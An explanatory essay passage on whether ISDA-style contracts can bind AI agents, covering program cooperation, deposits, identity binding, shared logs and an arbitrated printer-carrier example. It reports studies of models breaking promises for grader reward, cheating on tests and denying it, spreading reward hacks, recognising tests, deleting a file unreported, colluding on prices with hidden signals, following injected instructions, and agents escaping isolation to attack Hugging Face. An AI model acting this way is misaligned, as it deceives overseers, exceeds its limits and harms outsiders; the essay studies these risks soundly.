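Unlike the identical-text program, ISDA contracts can still work when their texts differ. Two firms can negotiate an unusual Schedule and still have an enforceable contract, because a court reads the terms and decides what they mean. The program cannot interpret a difference, so it cheats even when the only change is a harmless correction. An updated version would cause the same problem until every company had installed it, whereas ISDA's 1992 and 2002 forms have coexisted for years.

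The ISDA Schedule prevails over the printed text, so two firms can have identical printed forms and very different obligations. A programmer who copied this structure would compare only a fixed core of each agent's program and leave each company's choices in a separate file. If that file could override the core, a company could keep the core intact and add an instruction never to pay. The comparison would be safe only if the file could not change whether the program carries out the agreement.

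#### Looking at behaviour instead of text

Other programs try to predict what the opponent will do, however its code is written. One design cooperates only if it finds a proof that the other program will cooperate with it. Two programs of this design will cooperate with each other, even though each one's choice depends on the other's. This follows from a result in logic called Löb's theorem, which says that a system able to prove "if S is provable, then S is true" can also prove S. Let S be the statement that both programs cooperate. If a proof of S exists, both programs will find it and cooperate, which makes S true. The system can prove this, so it can also prove S, and the programs cooperate. Real programs can search only for proofs up to some length, but the result still holds if the limit is high enough.

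Oesterheld proposed a simpler program that cooperates outright with a small probability, say 5 per cent, and otherwise runs the other program and copies what it does. When two of these programs meet, each simulates the other until one simulated program cooperates outright, after about 20 steps on average, and the programs at every earlier step copy that choice. Against a program that always cheats, it loses out only 5 per cent of the time. The method gets harder with more players. With three, each simulation starts an average of 1.9 new ones, so the number of simulations grows exponentially.

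Both designs let separately written programs cooperate, but each program needs access to the other's code. Companies are unlikely to publish their agents' inner workings, and reading a language model's billions of parameters would not reveal how it will behave. *Lean-Verified Handshake* (Ondras) therefore proposes a wrapper that binds an agent to its declared choice, so nobody has to read the agent itself.

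*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when programs have only partial information about each other, such as which family of models the opponent comes from. Each program receives a set of probabilities about the opponent instead of its exact text. If those probabilities are the same for every opponent, the game is the ordinary prisoner's dilemma. In simulated games, more information led to more cooperation, including when the more successful programs spread at the expense of the others.

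Duclaux and colleagues see this partly as a warning. The openness that lets a buyer's agent and a seller's agent trust each other could also help two agents agree to hide mistakes when a company uses one to check the other's work.

### A contract for a logo

In June 2026, ClawBank and Shodai announced that two incorporated AI agents had negotiated, signed and carried out a Ricardian contract with each other, the cryptocurrency news outlet Unchained reported. A Ricardian contract, an idea the programmer Ian Grigg introduced in 1996, links a legal document to computer code that performs it. ClawBank sells legal and financial services for agents, such as company formation and bank accounts, and Shodai makes software for digital agreements.

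ClawBank's founder, Justice Conder, said he had given the agents one goal, to find another legal entity and buy or sell something. They chose to trade a logo. According to the companies, the agents agreed on the scope, price, deadline, terms of acceptance and a single milestone. They signed through an ordinary electronic signature service and linked the document to a smart contract run by Shodai.

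If the account is accurate, agents can take a small sale from the first offer to a signed document with little human help, using existing tools. Most formats for agent contracts have not got that far. *Agent TCP/IP* (Muttoni and Zhao, 2025), for instance, sets out a way for agents to license data and creative work to each other, with fields for governing law and dispute resolution, but illustrates it only with sample code.

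The sale is weak evidence about binding commitments, though. Both agents were ClawBank's, so no rival company had to decide whether to trust the other side. The deal was small, with only one milestone, and the companies reported no dispute, so it did not show whether the code and the legal document would have led to the same result if the logo had been late or poor. The account also comes from two companies with products to sell.

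It also did not settle who would pay for a failure. Muttoni and Zhao write that a legal wrapper around the code gives agents legal personhood, but a private contract cannot do that by itself. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Can Move Money, But They Can’t Pay for Their Mistakes* (2026) explains that existing US law does not hold agents responsible when something goes wrong. Incorporation gives the buyer a company to sue, but if the seller's company had taken the money and delivered nothing, the buyer could have recovered no more than the company owned.

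## Where the comparison with AI agents holds and where it fails

The ISDA contract relies on features of banks that a contract cannot create. A bank keeps the same legal identity for decades, owns assets that creditors can claim and trades with the same rivals every day. If it misses a payment, the other side soon knows. Outside a general crisis, banks tend to fail one at a time, and people have days to decide how to respond. Most AI agents have few of these features, but the companies behind them have several.

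| Condition | Do agents meet it? | Do their principals? | What could supply it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lasting identity | Rarely, since a new name costs little | Usually, though a new company is cheap too | Agent identifiers tied to a verified company |
| Assets to lose | Only what a principal provides | Yes, in very different amounts | Deposits, insurance, a parent company's guarantee |
| Repeated dealings | Often not, if an agent exists for one task | Yes, between regular trading partners | Standing agreements between companies |
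| Breaches others can see | For missed payments, but often not for leaks or deceit | The same | Shared signed records, audits, decoy data |
| Failures that come separately | Not if they share a model | Only in part, since many buy from the same developers | Different models, limits on exposure, larger reserves |
| Time for people to judge | No | Only if they build in delays | Waiting periods, automatic pauses, human approval |

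### Agents that can return under a new name

As with the swap, a party has reason to keep its promise if the gain from breaking it (G) is no more than the total it would lose in collateral (K), expected damages (pD) and future business (v/r).

Suppose an anonymous seller has an agent that earns $600 a year from one customer. At a discount rate of 6 per cent, that income is worth $10,000. The seller could gain only $3,000 by taking payment for work its agent never does, so the prospect of losing the customer is enough to keep the seller honest.

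Suppose the seller can bring the agent back the next day under a new name and win the same customer again. The seller then loses no future business by breaching, so v is zero. If the customer can't find out who the seller is, nobody can sue, and pD is zero too. The condition becomes G ≤ K, so the customer needs a deposit of $3,000 to cover the seller's whole gain. With 50 such customers, the seller would have to lock up $150,000. If that money could earn 5 per cent elsewhere, the deposits would cost $7,500 a year, a quarter of the agent's $30,000 income.

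Chan and colleagues propose a cheaper solution called identity binding, in which somebody verifies the identity of a person or company and links it to an agent or its actions, much as a number plate links a car to its owner. A trusted intermediary could keep the identity private and release it only when a customer has a legal claim. The customer could then sue the company and refuse to deal with any agent it runs, which would restore both missing terms in the formula. Binding also makes it harder for one person to run dozens of agents that vouch for one another.

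Companies can also be disposable. A bank needs a licence and substantial capital before it can reopen under another name, but a seller can register a new company cheaply. A customer therefore needs to know how long a company has existed, what it owns and whether a stronger company guarantees its debts. Dealers make similar checks on small funds.

It is also unclear what an agent's track record should apply to. A company may run hundreds of copies of an agent on the same model, each with its own history, tools and user. If one copy has handled small orders well for a year, a customer can infer little from that about another copy with access to a bank account. The company can be liable for all of its copies, but evidence of competence has to be tied to a specific combination of model, tools and instructions.

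### What a deposit can deter

Any deposit an agent puts up ultimately comes from its principal. At a bank, the people who weigh the gain from a breach against the cost work for the company that would lose the collateral. An AI agent, though, may break a promise even when its principal would lose heavily.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested how much a model's honesty depends on what it believes earns a reward. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 model from partway through a training run that included no safety training, and trained them further on invented documents. Some copies learned that their automated grader rewarded finishing tasks, and others that it rewarded honesty. Each copy then had to choose between finishing a programming task and keeping an explicit promise to a supervisor.

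A version of the model from late in the training run broke the promise 87 per cent of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded finishing, and 9 per cent if it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40 and 24 per cent. OpenAI never released these versions, so the results don't show how often its products break promises. They suggest that more training of this kind can make whether a model keeps its promises depend more on what it predicts a grader will reward, which may have nothing to do with who bears the loss from a breach.

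A company could describe the penalties in its agent's instructions. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested this approach with 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks. The strictest instructions listed the forbidden methods and warned that cheating would mean automatic failure. They cut the rate of cheating from 33.0 to 8.5 per cent, but eight models still passed some tasks by cheating. Instructions against cheating made four models cheat more. Some models also switched from searching the web for answers to probing the test's systems, which suggests that a list of prohibitions may lead models to misbehave in other ways.

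A deposit is therefore most useful for its effect on the principal. A company with $30,000 at stake has a reason to choose a reliable model, limit what it can do and check its work. The prospect of future business has the same effect. Walmart uses Pactum's software to negotiate with suppliers within set limits, according to Reid and colleagues. The suppliers' negotiators are still mostly human. If suppliers used agents too, each negotiation might involve a new copy of an agent, but the two companies would still expect to trade next year. On an open marketplace with thousands of one-off sellers, the agents and their principals may never deal with each other again.

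### Breaches that nobody notices

A bank that expects $1.5 million on Monday can check that day whether it has arrived, but misconduct by an AI agent can be much harder to detect. Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that the UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks and all five cheated. Most of them would not admit it when asked, so a customer cannot rely on an agent to report its own breaches.

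The performance condition assumes that the other side always discovers a breach. If it does so only with probability d, the condition becomes

G ≤ d(K + pD + v/r)

If a breach has a one-in-ten chance of being discovered, the collateral, expected damages and future business at stake must together be worth ten times the gain from the breach to deter it. A deposit that fully covers a missed payment may therefore be far too small to prevent a leak that is unlikely to be discovered.

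Each company usually records only what happens in its own systems, which makes discovery less likely. If a buyer's agent and a seller's agent disagree about what happened, neither company can inspect the other's system. Reid and colleagues suggest a shared log in which each company signs the record of its own agents' actions, and which nobody can alter undetected. A signature commits the company to its account of events, but it doesn't prove that the account was true or complete.

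### Many failures at once

Netting and collateral help a firm most when its counterparty fails and other dealers are still willing to replace the trades. They work less well when many firms fail together. This can happen in finance, as the government rescues of 2008 showed, but agents could fail together far more often because so many run on the same few models.

Suppose an underwriter covers 100 agents, each with a one-in-100 chance of failing on a given day, and keeps enough money to pay five claims. If the failures are independent, claims will exceed that reserve less than once in 1,000 days. If the agents share one model, and a fault in it makes them all fail together one day in 100, the underwriter will face 100 claims that day. The average is one claim a day in both cases. Using different models would reduce the risk, but a company may not know which models its counterparties use unless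 their agreement requires disclosure.

Bad conduct can also spread from one agent to another. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six leading models. The agents could see a shared record of their teammates' work, and some learned to cheat by satisfying an automated check without doing the work properly. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat succeed, 94 per cent cheated too, though they rarely cheated when working alone. 34 per cent of agents cheated even after an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat. In networks of 256 agents, 44 per cent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the rest.

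Competing companies would seldom share a record of this kind, so the findings apply most directly to agents within one company or on a common platform. In those settings, they suggest that the usual remedy of expelling the rule-breaker is less effective. Close-out ends A's dealings with B, but if other agents have already seen B's method work, some may copy it after B has gone.

### Time for people to judge

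ISDA's procedures for defaults and credit events usually give people days to act, though some steps need to be fast. A late termination notice can add to a firm's losses, so in January 2025 ISDA was developing an online hub to deliver these notices instantly, though a person still decides whether to send one.

An agent can make hundreds of deals before anyone looks at them. If it closes 600 purchases an hour and a manager needs two minutes to check each one, the manager can check 30 an hour, or 5 per cent. Companies could require human approval only for purchases above a certain value, but they would also need a daily limit, because an agent could otherwise split one $19,000 purchase into ten orders of $1,900.

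Reid and colleagues also suggest clearance periods, during which either principal can cancel a deal before it becomes final. This would suit an order for office furniture much better than an urgent computing job. They recommend automatic pauses, like those on stock exchanges, for sudden failures across a market. They point to the Flash Crash of 2010, when trading algorithms helped cause US shares to temporarily lose about $1 trillion in value. An automatic pause gives people time to find out who was at fault.

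### Promises about money and promises about conduct

Even if companies supplied every missing condition, the comparison with derivatives would still face a serious objection. Jeffrey Golden, who helped draft the first ISDA documents, says in ISDA's anniversary history that ISDA "never sought to standardise behaviour". He meant that firms could adapt its contract to their own needs, unlike the standardised trading on exchanges. But the remark also suggests a limit on the contract's use as a model, because a bank performs a swap by paying the right amount on the right day, however it behaves the rest of the time. Even the contract's other promises are ultimately about money, since the remedy for breaking one is to end the trades and calculate a sum.

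Much of what companies want from another company's agent concerns conduct, such as keeping their data confidential, bargaining honestly and refusing to fix prices with competitors. Human employees usually start with some idea of these standards, but Reid and colleagues note that an agent may have to be told them and may still give another instruction more weight.

Money is a poor substitute for an agent's promise not to leak data. A late payment with interest is nearly as good as a prompt one, but no payment makes leaked data secret again. Leaked data also has no replacement price of the kind dealers can quote for a swap. And while a payment falls due on a known date, there is no date on which the other side can confirm that the agent has kept its promise.

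Companies can agree in advance on a sum for each breach, which avoids an argument over the size of the loss. The sum may not match the actual loss, however, and English and American courts may refuse to enforce one that is out of all proportion to the interest it protects.

### What tests can price

The best reply to this objection is that people can test how an agent behaves and use the results to price the risk. Insurers do much the same with drivers, whose behaviour they can't control. Hua and colleagues lacked failure rates for their insurance formulas, but public tests have begun to provide similar data.

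The AI safety company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026 to measure how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. The tracker runs each model through 25 scenarios and averages the share of runs in which the agent cheated. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one scenario in which an agent had to free up space in shared file storage. The agent deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

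If a breach costs the customer $500, the expected loss per job is the cheating rate multiplied by $500.

| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated | Expected loss per job |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | $4.00 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% | $5.50 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% | $20.50 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% | $40.00 |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% | $93.00 |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% | $254.50 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% | $314.00 |

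The differences are large enough to matter to an insurer or a customer. A company could reasonably demand a much larger deposit from a supplier using Gemini 3.8 Flash than from one using GPT-6.2 Astra. The exact prices are less reliable. Claude Opus 5.5 also scored 4.1 per cent, but its uncertainty range is 1.2 to 7.8 per cent, so the expected loss could be from $6 to $39. The scenarios also measure cheating in a test, and an agent may cheat at quite a different rate in a customer's business.

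Tests are least informative about rare, expensive breaches. If an agent completes 1,000 test runs without leaking any data, its true leak rate could still be as high as about 0.3 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. If a leak would cost $5 million, the expected loss per job could be anywhere from zero to about $15,000. No insurer could set a sensible premium from that range.

A good score may also reflect a model's ability to recognise a test. Højmark and colleagues note that a model seeking a grader's approval can look the same as an honest one as long as the grader rewards honesty. In one transcript they selected, GPT-5.5 recognised their set-up as a test and chose the answer that favoured users. Gray Swan keeps its test items private, which makes it harder for developers to train on them but doesn't stop a model from detecting that a situation looks artificial.

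Whoever runs the tests also needs to be independent. According to Faisal, Gray Swan funds its own public tests and has a written policy on conflicts of interest, but it also sells private evaluations to AI developers. Chan and colleagues cite TRUSTe as a warning from the early web. It sold certificates for websites' privacy policies but often made no checks. Untrustworthy sellers have the most to gain from buying a certificate, and research found that the sites TRUSTe certified were less trustworthy than others.

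### Agreement and infrastructure

In an August 2026 study, Reid and colleagues at the Gradient Institute in Australia offer a useful way to decide which promises belong in a contract. They sort deployments by the rules the agents' owners share. One organisation may control all the agents, several organisations may share a set of rules, or agents may meet on the open internet with no common rules. Banks that use ISDA contracts are in the second group, which the researchers call federated governance.

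Shared rules have two layers. The agreement layer covers what the organisations promise one another, such as who is liable, how agents must behave and who decides disputes. The infrastructure layer covers the systems the agents use to interact, such as message formats, identity checks and shared logs. In finance, the ISDA contract belongs to the agreement layer and FIX to the infrastructure layer.

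The agreement and the message format each make up for a weakness in the other. A message format can require every order to include a field called "deadline", but one agent may read the field as the time of dispatch and the other as the time of arrival. Only an agreement can settle which meaning binds the companies. Conversely, two companies can promise almost anything on paper, but if their systems can't detect a breach, they depend largely on luck to discover one.

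Infrastructure can sometimes remove an agent's opportunity to break a promise about its conduct. Reid and colleagues describe a system in which an agent works only with placeholders, so it can't leak the details they stand for. It might arrange for a parcel to go to "customer 118" while separate software, which the agent can't read, prints the address on the label.

The study draws on published research and conversations with industry about an early-stage market. It describes possible controls but does not show how well they work together between real companies. According to the study, data on agents' failures remains scarce.

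### A standing agreement between a printer and a carrier

In a hypothetical example, a printing company's agent buys deliveries from a carrier, and the carrier's agent buys labels from the printing company. The agents place hundreds of small orders, so the two companies sign one agreement to cover them all.

| Part | What the companies agree |
|---|---|
| Definitions | An order exists when both agents have signed the same quantity, price and delivery time. "Confidential data" includes the printer's customer addresses. |
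| Schedule | Each agent can spend up to $20,000 an order. English law applies. A leak of confidential data costs $50,000. |
| Deposit | Each company places $30,000 with an independent custodian. |
| Events of default | A payment more than three business days late, a materially false statement by an agent, or a leak of confidential data |
| Close-out | The innocent company can end all open orders by notice. The two sides then add up what they owe, including the cost of replacing those orders, and reduce it to one sum. |
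| Amendment | Both companies must sign any change. A new AI model needs ten days' notice and must pass an agreed test. |
| Neutral decider | An arbitrator who has no business with either company or with the developers of their models, and who can inspect both companies' records |

*From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (Ruan, 2026) proposes a similar separation for agents in general. Different bodies would write the rules, carry out the work and judge it, and agents would forfeit deposits for misconduct. The foundation behind the proposal promotes its own digital token, and Ruan illustrates the proposal with a design rather than a trial. Still, keeping the judge separate from the parties avoids the conflict of interest that has troubled the Determinations Committees.

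A missed payment would be easy to handle under this agreement. Suppose the carrier fails to pay $27,000 for labels while the printer owes it $42,000 for deliveries. The printer sees this on the due date, gives notice after three business days and subtracts the $27,000 from the $42,000 it owes, so it doesn't need the deposit.

Suppose the carrier pays on time, but its agent offers a rival printing company the first printer's customer list in return for $12,000 off an order. The agreement fails almost at once, because the printer has no way of knowing about the leak. Every order and payment looks normal, and the leak happened in a conversation that the shared log doesn't cover.

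Six weeks later, the rival sends an advertisement to a decoy address that the printer had planted in the list. The printer knows its data has leaked and suspects the carrier, which was the only company to receive that version. But the leak doesn't appear in the carrier's signed records, and the carrier suggests a hacker was responsible. The arbitrator needs the carrier's full conversation logs to decide. If the agreement didn't require the carrier to keep them, the printer might lose.

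If the logs exist and the arbitrator finds for the printer, the financial terms work well. The printer owes $42,000 for past deliveries. The carrier owes $27,000 for labels, plus the extra $6,000 the printer must pay someone else to make the deliveries it has already booked. Without the leak, the printer would therefore owe a net $9,000. With the $50,000 for the leak, the carrier owes a net $41,000. The deposit covers $30,000 of this, and the printer has to collect the other $11,000 from the carrier.

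The result is an exact sum that may have little to do with the damage. If the printer loses customers worth $200,000 a year, $50,000 is far too little. The rival still has the list, and the people on it receive nothing because they are not parties to the agreement.

The agreement would not have deterred the leak either. If the printer discovers it, the carrier loses $45,000, which the printer can take from the deposit and from what it owes the carrier. The printer has perhaps an 80 per cent chance of collecting the remaining $11,000, which adds $8,800 to the carrier's expected loss. If the carrier would also lose $3,000 a year in profit from the printer, worth $50,000 at a discount rate of 6 per cent, the total is about $104,000. With a one-in-ten chance of discovery, the expected loss is $10,400, less than the $12,000 saving.

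Even that calculation holds only if somebody at the carrier made a choice. A third party might have tricked the agent with instructions hidden in a message. Reid and colleagues cite a study that found 506 such attempts in 72 hours on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. A larger penalty would still encourage the carrier to protect its agent, but it can't deter an agent following a stranger's instructions. Placeholders would have protected the addresses whether the agent was greedy or deceived, so the printer would do better to insist on them than to double the deposit.

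### When cooperation harms outsiders

The printer's customers suffered from a broken promise, but outsiders can also suffer when agents keep their promises to each other. CT-Bench measured success by the two players' combined score. Two sellers that agreed to charge more would do well on that measure, at their customers' expense.

Suppose two sellers each make $60 a day when they compete and $100 when both keep prices high. If one undercuts the other, it makes $150, and this temptation is why price-fixing agreements often collapse. But if each seller deposits $60 and forfeits it for cutting its price, undercutting earns only $90, so both keep their prices high. A human cartel can't safely put this term in a contract because courts refuse to enforce price-fixing agreements. A smart contract could hold the deposits and pay them out without a court. Customers would then lose the protection they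 get from that refusal.

Agents may not need an explicit agreement to keep prices high. Each could learn separately that its rivals match every price cut and that high prices are more profitable. Reid and colleagues cite research on German petrol stations, where margins in markets with two or three sellers rose by roughly 36 per cent after they adopted pricing algorithms. Those programs were simpler than today's agents and had no direct way to communicate. Agents that can write to one another could also hide signals in their choice of words or the timing of their bids.

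Agents can also harm an outsider by working together towards a goal none of their owners chose. In July 2026, according to Faisal, about 1,200 OpenAI agents meant to work in isolation exchanged more than 70,000 messages during a cybersecurity test. Agents in the test escaped and attacked Hugging Face, a company that had no part in the test. All of them belonged to one organisation, so a better contract between companies would not have prevented the attack.

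Reid and colleagues recommend that a marketplace watch for prices that move together and suspend the agents involved. They also say the shared rules must make such controls compulsory, since sellers profit from collusion and have little reason to adopt the controls on their own. But the sellers may write those rules, and a marketplace that charges a percentage of each sale earns more when prices are high. Competition authorities would therefore need their own access to the records, and customers would need a way to complain about an agreement they never signed.
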